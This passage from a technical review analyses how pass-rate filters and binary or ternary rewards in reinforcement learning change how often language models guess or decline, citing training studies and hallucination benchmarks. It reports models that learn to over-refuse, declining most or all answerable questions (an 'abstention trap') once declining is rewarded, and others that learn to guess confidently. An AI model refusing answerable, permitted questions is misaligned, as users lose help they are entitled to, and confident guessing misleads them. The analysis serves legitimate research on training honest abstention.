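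These updates also affect how the model responds to the discarded problems, since it uses the same parameters for every problem. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured this kind of spillover in models that judged whether programs had bugs. They gave the models a fixed reward for calling a program correct and a larger one for reporting a bug with an input that triggered it. When the average reward for a bug report on a faulty program was three times the reward for calling it correct, two models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy, although calling those programs correct was also rewarded. By the same mechanism, a model that learns never to decline on the problems it can sometimes solve will probably decline less on the ones it can't. With a binary reward, leaving the never-solved problems in the data does nothing to prevent this.

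### Exceptions to the zero

The main exception is a penalty on drift from the original model, which, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, still acts when all rewards are equal. If the original model sometimes declined, the penalty pulls the trained model back towards declining. A filter that drops a group of answers with equal rewards also removes this pull.

How strong is it? Che and colleagues treat answering or declining as a single choice and work out where the reward and the penalty balance. If each problem had its own separate parameter, the log-odds of answering would settle at

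original log-odds + (gain from answering) / β

where β is the weight of the penalty. Under a binary reward, the gain from answering is the chance p that the answer is right. For a problem with p = 0.2 and a typical β of 0.01, the log-odds rise by 20, which multiplies the odds of answering by nearly 500 million. The penalty is useless there. For a problem with p = 0 the log-odds don't move at all, so the penalty alone would preserve whatever declining the original model did. A never-solved problem could therefore act as a weak brake on the spillover from other problems. Neither *DAPO* nor *Magistral* uses the penalty, so their filters remove no such brake.

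Algorithms with a learned value function, such as PPO, are another exception. In PPO's simplest setting, the advantage of a token is the final reward minus the network's prediction at that point. If the network predicts 0.1 at the start of a problem and all eight rollouts earn 0, all eight start with an advantage of −0.1. The group now produces an update, but refusals and wrong answers start with the same penalty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a variant with the same effect, in which each reward is compared with a fixed constant instead of the group's average. Agrawal and colleagues have a second model score the individual reasoning steps whenever every rollout earns 0. The effect on declining then depends on how the second model scores a refusal.

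Even a small reward for format can make matters worse by teaching the model to guess. In *Magistral*, a mathematics answer must appear inside a box to earn the 0.1 format reward. Suppose that on a never-solved problem the model gives six boxed wrong answers and twice writes "I don't know" without a box. A binary reward would score all eight responses the same, so the model would learn nothing from them. With the format reward, and leaving out the smaller bonuses and penalties, the two refusals score lowest. Standard GRPO would give them advantages of −1.73 each, and the wrong answers +0.58. (*Magistral* rescales advantages across a batch instead, which changes their sizes but generally not their signs.)

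Training can also make declining more likely indirectly. When a wrong answer becomes less likely, some of the lost probability can shift to declining. This shift is small in a model that rarely declines, because likelier alternatives take most of the probability.

### With a ternary reward, the filter's test matters

A ternary reward scores the refusals in the first group differently from the errors. The six wrong answers get −1 and the two refusals get 0, so the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each refusal then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Under a binary reward, each correct answer also has an advantage of +1.73 when two of eight are correct, so GRPO reinforces declining on this problem as strongly as it would reinforce solving another problem at that pass rate.

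*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with this reward, calls groups of only wrong answers and refusals "pro-abstention" and groups with a refusal and at least one correct answer "anti-abstention". The condition in *DAPO* counts correct answers, so it discards every pro-abstention group and keeps every anti-abstention one. The condition in *Magistral* requires only that rewards differ, so it keeps both.

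Software called DAPO may apply either test. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes dynamic sampling as keeping groups whose rewards have a non-zero standard deviation, which is the test in *Magistral*. nano-verl's guide, *Recipe*, lets the user choose which quantity the filter checks. Its example uses accuracy, and the listed alternatives include the score and the reward. Two teams could therefore report the same algorithm and the same ternary reward, even though only one of them trained on the group of six wrong answers and two refusals.

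The difference also limits the theorem of Che and colleagues. They cite DAPO as a filter that leaves the expected push per rollout unchanged, but their proof covers only the removal of groups with identical rewards. With a ternary reward, the condition printed in *DAPO* also discards groups with unequal rewards, which changes the expected push.

With some rewards, a correctness filter removes the whole incentive to decline. The reward in *KARL* depends on whether any rollout in the group is correct. If at least one is, refusals and wrong answers both earn −1. If none is, refusals earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. Declining therefore earns a positive reward only in never-solved groups. The condition from *DAPO* would remove those groups, and every remaining group would give +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, which is a binary reward.

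There are still reasons to discard these groups. *KARL* found that, early in training, groups of only wrong answers and refusals outnumbered the other groups that bear on declining, and argued that they push a model to refuse before it has found out what it can answer. Chen and Li also object that such groups reward not answering but contain no example of how to solve the problem. *KARL* uses a binary reward for half of the data in its first stage so that these groups have no effect there. A correctness filter is much less selective, because it would remove all of them for the whole of training, and a developer who copied the filter from a recipe for improving accuracy might not know this.

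### Problems that pass the filter can still teach declining

It would be wrong to conclude that a correctness filter leaves only problems the model ought to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model is right with probability p when it answers, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

Che and colleagues trace this rule to the engineer C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. With a penalty of 0.25 for a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 20%. That threshold rises to 50% with a penalty of 1 and to about 82% with a penalty of 4.5. A binary reward has no penalty (λ = 0), so any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile.

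The probability p is calculated only from the rollouts in which the model answers. A group of eight rollouts with two correct, four wrong and two declined has a pass rate of 25%, but a third of the model's answers are correct. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of answers that are correct to estimate whether the model should decline.

Developers can raise the success rate below which a model should decline by rewarding it for declining, without punishing errors. Chen and Li show that such a reward has the same effect as a larger penalty. Giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for an error is equivalent under GRPO to giving +1, 0 and −1, because the second set is the first doubled and lowered by 1. Bottman and Oblomkov used rewards of this kind on grade-school mathematics, with a small model that was right on about 70% of the training problems when it answered.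 For that model, "I don't know" becomes the better choice on average once its reward exceeds about 70% of the reward for a correct answer. But the threshold applies to each problem separately, so a model that is right 70% of the time overall should still decline on problems where it is right 20% of the time.

Many problems below the line pass the filters. *DAPO* keeps a problem that the model solves once in 16 rollouts, and Microsoft's much stricter rule keeps anything from 10% to 80%. The group in the fifth row of the table has two correct answers, so a correctness filter keeps it, and each refusal still gets an advantage of +0.30. (Wei and colleagues would class this group as anti-abstention, but their reward gives a refusal a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones.) Pan and colleagues increase the advantage of each refusal by adding 1 − 2p after the usual calculation,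 with p estimated from the group. That raises the +0.30 to about +0.63. In a never-solved group, it raises +1.73 to +2.73, if the filter keeps the group.

How much of the lesson does a correctness filter remove, then? Take a problem on which the model is correct in 5% of rollouts, wrong in 70% and declines in 25%. Chen and Li give the chance that a group has unequal rewards but no correct answer. For a group of eight it is

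0.95⁸ − 0.70⁸ − 0.25⁸

or about 61%. With a penalty of 1 and advantages that only subtract the mean, those groups supply about 79% of the total push towards declining on this problem. The groups that contain a correct answer supply the other 21%. If the model is correct in 25% of rollouts, wrong in 50% and declines in 25%, only about 10% of groups fall to the filter, but they hold 36% of the push. The filter weakens the lesson most where the model is least likely to be right.

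If the penalty for wrong answers, λ, is small, the filter can teach the model not to decline when it should. A group of eight with at least one correct answer and one refusal has at most six wrong answers. A refusal beats the group's average only if λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of correct ones, so λ must be above 1/6. With λ = 0.1, no group of eight that passes a correctness filter can make declining more likely, even though declining is the better choice under the reward rule whenever the model is less than about 9% likely to be right. For groups of 16, λ must be above 1/14, or about 0.07. A developer who chose a mild penalty to avoid excessive refusal could end up with training that never reinforces declining.

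Keeping the failed groups can instead teach a model to decline too often. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) proves that in any group of only wrong answers and refusals, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty λ. With six wrong answers and two refusals, the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73 whether λ is 0.1 or 10. The paper's search agent, trained this way with λ = 0.1, refused 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Subtracting the mean without dividing kept the penalty's effect proportional to its size.

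The division can also shift the confidence threshold above which the model learns to answer. Che and colleagues consider a model that already declines so often that a group seldom contains more than one answer. In a group of eight, a lone correct answer then gets an advantage of +2.65 and a lone wrong one gets −2.65, however large the penalty, so the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, and a model that is right 60% of the time would lose 1.2 points on average for each answer it learned to give. A reward-difference filter therefore preserves the signal from never-solved problems, but whether that signal has the right strength depends on how the software computes advantages.

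### An offline filter removes its cases for good

An online filter keeps never-solved problems in the dataset. If the developer replaces a correctness test with a reward-difference test partway through training, or switches from a binary to a ternary reward, the model can start learning from those problems the next time they come up. An offline filter removes them before training, so the model can't learn from them even if the developer makes these changes later.

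Under a ternary reward, the online test in *Magistral* would keep a group of wrong answers and refusals, but the offline filter had already removed the problems that the grading model never solved. Those problems are the clearest examples of when to decline, if they are sound. Wei and colleagues use almost the same test to identify never-solved questions rather than remove them. They sample 256 answers to each question and mark it as outside the model's knowledge if none is correct. Some of their comparison methods then train the model to answer "I don't know" to these questions.

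Rarely solved problems that pass an offline filter will still produce many groups with no correct answer, and some of those failed responses may be refusals.

Under a binary reward, filtering out never-solved problems offline does not directly discourage a model from declining, and may slightly help preserve that behavior. If such a problem stayed in training, it would have no effect until the model first solved it, and after that it could only discourage declining.

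### Changing only the reward or only the filter

The reward and the filter are thus separate obstacles. Removing the filter doesn't help if the reward stays binary, as *KARL* illustrates. It trained two models with a binary reward on 19,200 factual questions, drawn at random rather than selected by difficulty. When told that it could decline, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 32.5% of test questions before training and none afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 6.0% to none. Both models stopped declining even though never-solved questions were presumably common in the training data.

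Changing the reward while keeping a correctness filter can also fail, though the evidence for this is arithmetic rather than a training run. With the filter in place, the reward from *KARL* would become binary again, and a ternary reward with a small penalty would never favour declining. A penalty of 1 would still teach some declining, but the hardest problems would contribute much less to it.

The timing of the reward for declining also matters. In one test, *KARL* used only the binary reward in the first stage of training and switched to its own reward for the second. The Llama model ended up declining no questions, compared with 40.6% when half of the first stage had used the new reward. The model had already stopped producing refusals when the reward for declining was introduced, and GRPO can only reinforce what appears in the rollouts. If a model declines once in a thousand rollouts,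 fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a refusal to reward.

In mathematics, this may be the harder problem. The same two models declined only 0.5% of GSM8K problems before any training, even with a prompt that invited them to decline. They solved well over 80% of these problems, so they had little reason to decline, and they might decline more often on competition problems. At a rate of 0.5%, though, about 96% of groups of eight answers would contain no refusal. If all eight answers were wrong, a ternary reward would give each −1, and either filter would discard the group.

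## Do models trained on filtered problems guess more?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers often makes models guess more, but nobody has shown that filtering is the reason. Some of the clearest drops in how often models decline to answer come from training runs without a pass-rate filter, and some search agents became more cautious after reinforcement learning. No published study appears to have changed only the filter and measured how often the model declines to answer.

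### Refusals collapsed without a filter

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models say that they can't answer a problem that has no answer. The problems had to look solvable, so they had OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini rewrite problems from DeepScaleR, which the Polaris team also used. o3-mini could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something not mentioned in the problem, or remove the question itself. For example, one problem concerns subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 2015, but the rewritten version mentions only a set of "some positive integers". o3-mini could leave a problem unchanged if no change was plausible.

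Two of the researchers reviewed 300 samples and judged about 87% of o3-mini's rewrites successful. They agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.52), probably because it takes mathematical skill to tell whether an olympiad problem still has an answer. For testing, the researchers used 246 human-verified rewrites.

Shi and colleagues then trained four models on about 40,000 DeepScaleR problems for 200 steps of PPO. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. In the standard run, all the problems were the original, answerable ones and the reward was binary. After this training, none of the four models refused more than 2% of the unanswerable test problems. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. Shi and colleagues put the largest relative falls in refusal rate at more than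 80%, but the rates were already low before training, when the models refused at most about 20% of unanswerable problems on average.

Filtering apparently explains none of this drop in refusals. Shi and colleagues describe no selection by pass rate. They set aside 300 random problems for evaluation and trained on the rest. Their software sampled only one rollout per problem at a time, so an online filter would have had no groups to discard. DeepScaleR contains many very easy and very hard problems, so the training data presumably included many that were never solved. Refusals vanished anyway, as they did in *KARL* and as one would expect under a binary reward. A filter might have made refusals fall faster, but they could hardly have fallen further than the 0–2% they reached without one.

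### The 10% remedy

Shi and colleagues also replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. The table shows refusal rates after standard training and after training on this mixture.

| Model | Rewritten problems | Human-written word problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
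| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The last column is the weakest evidence, although it looks the most impressive because the models had trained only on mathematics. Every question in that test lacks an answer (one asks where all aliens are located), so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. The mathematics results are better evidence that the models learned to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, because the models could still solve answerable ones. Their average accuracy on five sets of answerable problems fell by 2.0 to 3.6 points, depending on the model, although one model lost 10 points on AMC 2023.

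With the smaller share, the remedy failed on the smallest model, possibly because the model wrote "I don't know" too rarely to receive much reward for it. That model needed a mixture of 30% before it refused about 90% of the time.

A recipe that does filter may also discard most of the unanswerable problems a developer adds beforehand, if the model rarely refuses to answer them. The software treats "I don't know" as the correct answer to an unanswerable problem, so a model that refuses 1% of the time has a pass rate of 1% on it. Sixteen attempts would all fail about 85% of the time, and an offline filter would then remove the problem as never-solved.

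Even with the mixture, a model still earned 0 for refusing a hard but answerable problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure whether their models refused more often on answerable problems beyond their ability, which make up much of what a filter discards.

### Confidence rises as well

A model can become more confident in its wrong answers even when it has no option to decline. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on DeepScaleR and tested it on AIME 2024, with eight attempts at each problem. They grouped the answers by confidence and, for groups whose average confidence exceeded their accuracy, added up the gaps, weighted by group size. This positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Unlike the more common expected calibration error, it leaves out groups with too little confidence.

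Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 over the same training, and it varied less from answer to answer. A model that is 98% confident in nearly everything has little basis for declining to answer. The increase in error is modest, though, and the evidence for it comes from one model and a test of 30 problems.

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the reward. They state that any policy with the highest possible accuracy must put all its probability on a single correct response. This is too strong, because a policy could spread its probability over several correct responses and be just as accurate. But a reward for correctness alone does not discourage misplaced confidence, whether or not the problems are filtered. Ma and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, do not describe any filtering by pass rate.

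Other evidence suggests that reasoning training in general makes models guess more. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on questions they should decline, compared successive stages of training and found that RLVR made abstention worse, even though reasoning training improved accuracy. Making models larger had almost no effect on abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models tended to be better at answering. In both comparisons, the data, the reward and any filter changed together, so neither isolates the effect of filtering.

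Some overconfidence also comes from training stages that don't normally use pass rates. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, followed four open recipes from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy widened by 9.3 percentage points. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised training left a 4-billion-parameter model well calibrated, while GRPO and preference optimisation both worsened its calibration. In that experiment, however, the worse response in each mathematics and trivia pair was an empty string, which teaches a model to prefer any answer to no answer.

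Moon's results also include one that fits poorly with the idea that filtering is decisive. Moon told models that answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 75% likely to be right. Olmo 3 declined between 48% and 70% of questions, depending on the stage of training, while Tulu 3, an older open model, declined 5–6%. Olmo 3 was far more willing to decline even though its team discards groups with identical rewards during reinforcement learning. The two training recipes differ in too many other ways for this comparison to rule out that filtering encourages guessing, but a model trained with an online filter evidently doesn't have to guess every time.

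### Search agents that held back

Agents that look things up before answering are a counterexample to the general trend. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) used seven sets of factual questions to compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four search agents trained by reinforcement learning. Another model judged whether the search results at each turn were clear and sufficient. The researchers called an agent overconfident if it gave a final answer without ever finding good evidence, and overcautious if it found good evidence but gave no answer.

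| | Overconfident | Overcautious | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Untrained model with worked examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Overconfident answering fell by almost half. Part of this drop could reflect better searching, since an agent that finds good evidence can't count as overconfident, but the trained agents were also less likely to answer at every level of evidence. Calibration improved much less, because the agents also declined to answer more often when they had enough evidence. Worked examples in the prompt produced more than half of the calibration improvement without any training.

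"Calibration" here means answering when the evidence is good and not otherwise, so the result doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues, who measured confidence in answers. At most turns, the agents could also search again instead of answering, which a model working on a mathematics problem can't do. Another search might lead to a correct answer and a reward, so waiting can be worthwhile even when the reward is binary.

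The most cautious of the four agents, Search-R1, was overconfident in 22.6% of cases and overcautious in 18.7%. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) gave the same agent a fixed set of passages and no chance to search. The agent declined 42% of the questions in one collection, compared with 30% for a baseline model. The paper suggests that it said "I don't know" when it would otherwise have searched again. Another agent trained by reinforcement learning, R-Search, declined less than any other model in that test, so such training does not always make search agents cautious. Neither study groups the agents by how their developers selected training questions, so their results, like the falls in refusal, provide little evidence about filtering.

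### How often current models guess

The strongest models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent AI testing firm, introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures to answer correctly in which it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. The table gives results from autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in late October, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

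| Model | Earlier version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 59% |

The rate covers only questions the model doesn't get right, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers overall. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions.

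Rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. It then rose to 59% in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Rates also depend on the questions. Argon scored 15% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and 4% a month later, after Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that were public or too easy, added new ones and revised faulty ones.

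A different test can reverse the order. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT Astra, presumably GPT-6 Astra, abstained on 63% of the questions, more than any other model. Two earlier ChatGPT models almost never abstained. When a wrong option replaced the correct one, all eight models abstained somewhat more, but the change was statistically clear for only two of them. Much of the abstaining therefore looks like a general tendency rather than a response to whether the model could find the answer.

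OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not disclose enough about these models' training to show which problems they discarded or how they rewarded declining to answer, so nobody outside the companies can attribute any of these rates to filtering. A lab could use the same filter and get a rate of 4% or 59% by changing the reward or another stage of training.

### The missing experiment

The closest study to a controlled test is Lian's comparison of training with and without dynamic sampling, which reported accuracy and computation but not how often the models declined to answer. A proper test would train four copies of one model with the same amount of computation, one for each combination of keeping or dropping never-solved problems and using a binary or ternary reward. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests what to expect on problems the model can't solve.

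| | Never-solved problems kept | Never-solved problems dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | Declining falls close to zero | Much the same |
| Ternary reward | Declining rises | Declining rises less, or not at all if the penalty for errors is small |

The filter would have to count correct answers, because one that tests for differences in reward would make the two ternary runs nearly identical. It should also keep always-solved problems, which most published filters remove. The cleanest version would exclude the effect of refilling by sampling the same number of rollouts in every run and ignoring the failed groups in the two filtered runs. A second version with refilling would be closer to what developers do.

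Finding test problems that the model really can't solve takes care. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined a set of hard problems on which earlier work had reported very little improvement. Membership of the set was much less stable than the label suggested, and performance on the problems did improve during training, at about a third of the rate for ordinary ones. A test set chosen from a few failed attempts before training would therefore include some problems that one of the four models later learns to solve. It would be better to have every trained model attempt each problem many times, with no option to decline, and keep only the problems that all four always fail.

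The experiment would also need solvable test problems, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look perfect. The ternary runs could produce such a model. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of the time. If the models from both ternary runs refused that often, comparing them would not reveal any effect of the filter.

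The wording of the prompt can affect abstention enough to hide other effects. Moon found that adding one line, which limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. All four runs would need the same prompt, preferably one under which the starting model already abstains occasionally, and the test should use several wordings. Each run would also need a few repeats to show how much the results vary by chance.

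Suppose the models decline 2% of the unsolvable problems in both binary-reward runs, but in the ternary-reward runs they decline 60% without the filter and 35% with it. The filter would then have lowered the rate of declining by 25 percentage points, but only when training rewarded declining.

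## What happens when declining is rewarded on problems the model fails?

When training rewards a model for declining questions it fails, the model learns to decline many that it would have answered wrongly. It also declines some that it would have answered correctly, and in several experiments it ended up declining everything. Most of the evidence concerns factual questions. Only two studies trained models on mathematics, and in those the refusals only loosely matched the problems the models failed.

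### Four versions of one model

*KARL* has the fullest comparison. It trained two models on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions from real web searches. The models answered in at most 64 tokens, without writing out their reasoning, and a larger model judged the answers. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did on questions it had not trained on.

| Reward in training | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Share of answers that were right |
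|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, prompt allows declining | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41% |
| Binary | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 56% |
| Ternary (+1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75% |
| *KARL* | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 72% |

Most later work starts from the ternary reward in TruthRL, which cut wrong answers from 55.3% to 11.5%, but the model also answered fewer questions correctly than before training. The method in *KARL* was meant to avoid that loss by rewarding declining only in groups with no correct rollout. It applies this reward to half of the data for the first half of training, with a binary reward for the rest, and then to all of the data.

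The best version depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses less than about half a point, the model trained on the binary reward scores highest. The *KARL* model scores highest when the penalty is between about 0.5 and 1.5 points, and the ternary model does when it is larger. *KARL* ranks the models by a reliability score from earlier work, on which its method comes first with 66.8, against 59.8 for the ternary reward.

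After training on the ternary reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 11.9% of the questions correctly, down from 23.0% before training, and declined 83.0%. When trained on the *KARL* reward instead, it answered 26.3% correctly and declined 49.5%.

The *KARL* reward and the ternary reward have the same effect on never-solved groups. Both give a refusal a higher reward than a wrong answer, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in how much higher. They differ on groups with at least one correct answer, where *KARL* penalises a refusal as heavily as an error. If one rollout in a group of eight declines and the other seven answer, the ternary reward favours declining, on average, when the model's answers are right less than 50% of the time. With the *KARL* reward, that threshold is about 22%, so the model learns to attempt many questions that it will usually get wrong.

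That break-even point falls as the group size grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a lucky success. It is about 33% with four rollouts and 14% with sixteen. The experiments in *KARL* are partly consistent with this. With groups of four, the model declined 56.8% of the questions and answered only 32.2% correctly, well short of its results with groups of eight. Increasing the group size to sixteen made almost no further difference.

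*KARL* also compares training on hard and easy questions, selected by having the untrained Llama model attempt each training question ten times. The average pass rate was about 10% in the hard set and about 90% in the easy set. After training on the hard set, the model declined 38.6% of the test questions and got 18.4% wrong, nearly the same as with the ordinary data. After training on the easy set, it declined 0.5% and got 51.0% wrong. The easy set leaves out far more than never-solved questions, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of removing only those. It does show that rewarding a model for declining doesn't teach it to decline if it rarely fails the training questions.

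### How a model comes to decline everything

Never-solved groups can also ruin a training run. *KARL* sampled eight responses per question from both models, on NaturalQuestions and the easier TriviaQA. Only groups that contain a refusal and at least one other kind of response can change how often a model declines, and most of these held only wrong answers and refusals.

When a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals get a positive advantage. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, the update also makes it more likely to decline other questions, including ones it would have answered correctly. Refusals then appear in more groups and are reinforced more often. Once all eight rollouts decline, they earn the same reward, so the group provides no signal that would lead the model to answer again. *KARL* calls this the abstention trap. With 64 questions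 per update, the model trained on the ternary reward soon declined every question. Accuracy also dropped early in training with 128 and 256 questions per update, though less severely.

A filter that requires at least one correct answer would discard the groups that start this process. Developers adopted such filters for other reasons, but anyone who removes the filter while adding a reward for declining loses this protection.

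### The theory of the collapse

Che and colleagues give a mathematical account of why the collapse is so hard to reverse. Let P be the probability that the model answers a question instead of declining it. Changing the parameters that control this choice changes the expected reward by an amount proportional to

P × (1 − P)

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers one time in a hundred, and practically zero when it answers even less often. The KL penalty's pull on this choice is multiplied by the same factor, so it weakens along with the reward signal and can't be relied on to bring the model back towards its original behaviour, as is usually hoped.

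In their analysis, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average. If a wrong answer costs λ, this means that the model's average success rate is below λ/(1 + λ), the rate at which answering breaks even.
- The questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer. If each question had its own, the model would learn to decline only the questions it should.
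- Declining is one of the responses the model can choose during training.

One of their simulations shows why the average matters. The model is right 90% of the time on some questions and 20% on the others, for an average of 55%. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering has a higher expected reward than declining if the model's chance of being right is above 50%, and the model does not collapse. A penalty of 4.5 raises that threshold to 82%. The model should then answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones, but it learns to decline them all because the losses on the hard questions outweigh the gains on the easy ones. Filtering out the hard questions would raise the average to 90%, above the threshold, so the first condition would no longer hold.

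The results in *KARL* fit this condition fairly well. Before training, Llama was right on 41% of the questions it answered, and Qwen on 34%. Both rates are below the 50% that the ternary reward requires, and Qwen, which was further below, ended up declining more.

The collapse is easy to miss on a training chart because the reward rises throughout. A model that loses points by answering everything can raise its average reward to zero by answering nothing. Che and colleagues show that, under further technical assumptions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

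They also tested the theory on real models. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on a mix of factual questions it answered well and questions it answered badly, using its first token to choose whether to answer or refuse. On a separate set of 500 questions it knew, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. The model could still answer correctly 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

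In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from badly answered questions but kept the KL penalty on them. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three repeats. This is the best evidence that hard questions cause the collapse and that removing their reward signal prevents it, although the researchers removed it from all badly answered questions, not only the never-solved ones.

A larger model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast. It recovered after about 6,000 updates, so the collapse isn't always permanent, but most training runs would have ended long before then. Che and colleagues ran this test only once.

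### Which filters would prevent it?

The filter has to count correct answers. Che and colleagues prove that discarding only groups with identical rewards can't stop the collapse. Such a filter keeps the groups made up of wrong answers and refusals, which cause the collapse.

An offline filter also may not stop a model from learning to decline almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* trained agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer factual questions that require several Wikipedia searches. Before training, the team removed every question that a trial model got wrong in all of its attempts or right in all of them. With a fixed reward of 0.05 for declining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the agent still declined 99.9% of the time. An offline filter keeps questions with low pass rates, and many groups of attempts at them will contain no correct answer. At a pass rate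 of 5%, this happens in 44% of groups of sixteen, the size used here.

The model's starting ability seems to matter more. When the team first trained the agent on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, fixed rewards for declining of between 0.2 and 0.8 led it to decline 24% to 44% of the questions, with no collapse. At a reward of 0.8, declining had a higher expected reward than answering unless the agent was more than 80% likely to be right, and it was right on only about 55% of questions when it hardly ever declined. The first of the three conditions therefore seems to have held, but the theory treats it as necessary for collapse, not sufficient. The agents were also rewarded for citing good evidence, which may have kept them searching and answering.

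### How the size of the reward changes the outcome

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied only the reward for declining, r. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The table gives the shares of correct, declined and wrong responses for each value of r.

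| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / declined / wrong | Qwen-3-4B: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

Neither model declined any problems when the reward for declining was −0.5. With four possible answers, a blind guess is right 25% of the time and also earns −0.5 on average, so declining never had an advantage.

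The other rows follow the pattern that Che and colleagues predict. Before training, Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it answered. It kept answering when the break-even point was 37.5%, declined most questions when it was 50%, and declined them all at 65%. Qwen was right on about 71% of the questions it answered, above every break-even point in the table, and it never collapsed. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

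With a reward of 0 for declining, the usual choice in ternary schemes, training did not improve Qwen's results. Correct answers fell from 65.4% to 55.7%, while wrong answers barely changed, from 27.3% to 27.0%. Wrong answers fell sharply only at a reward of 0.3, where correct answers also dropped by 17 points.

### Mathematics

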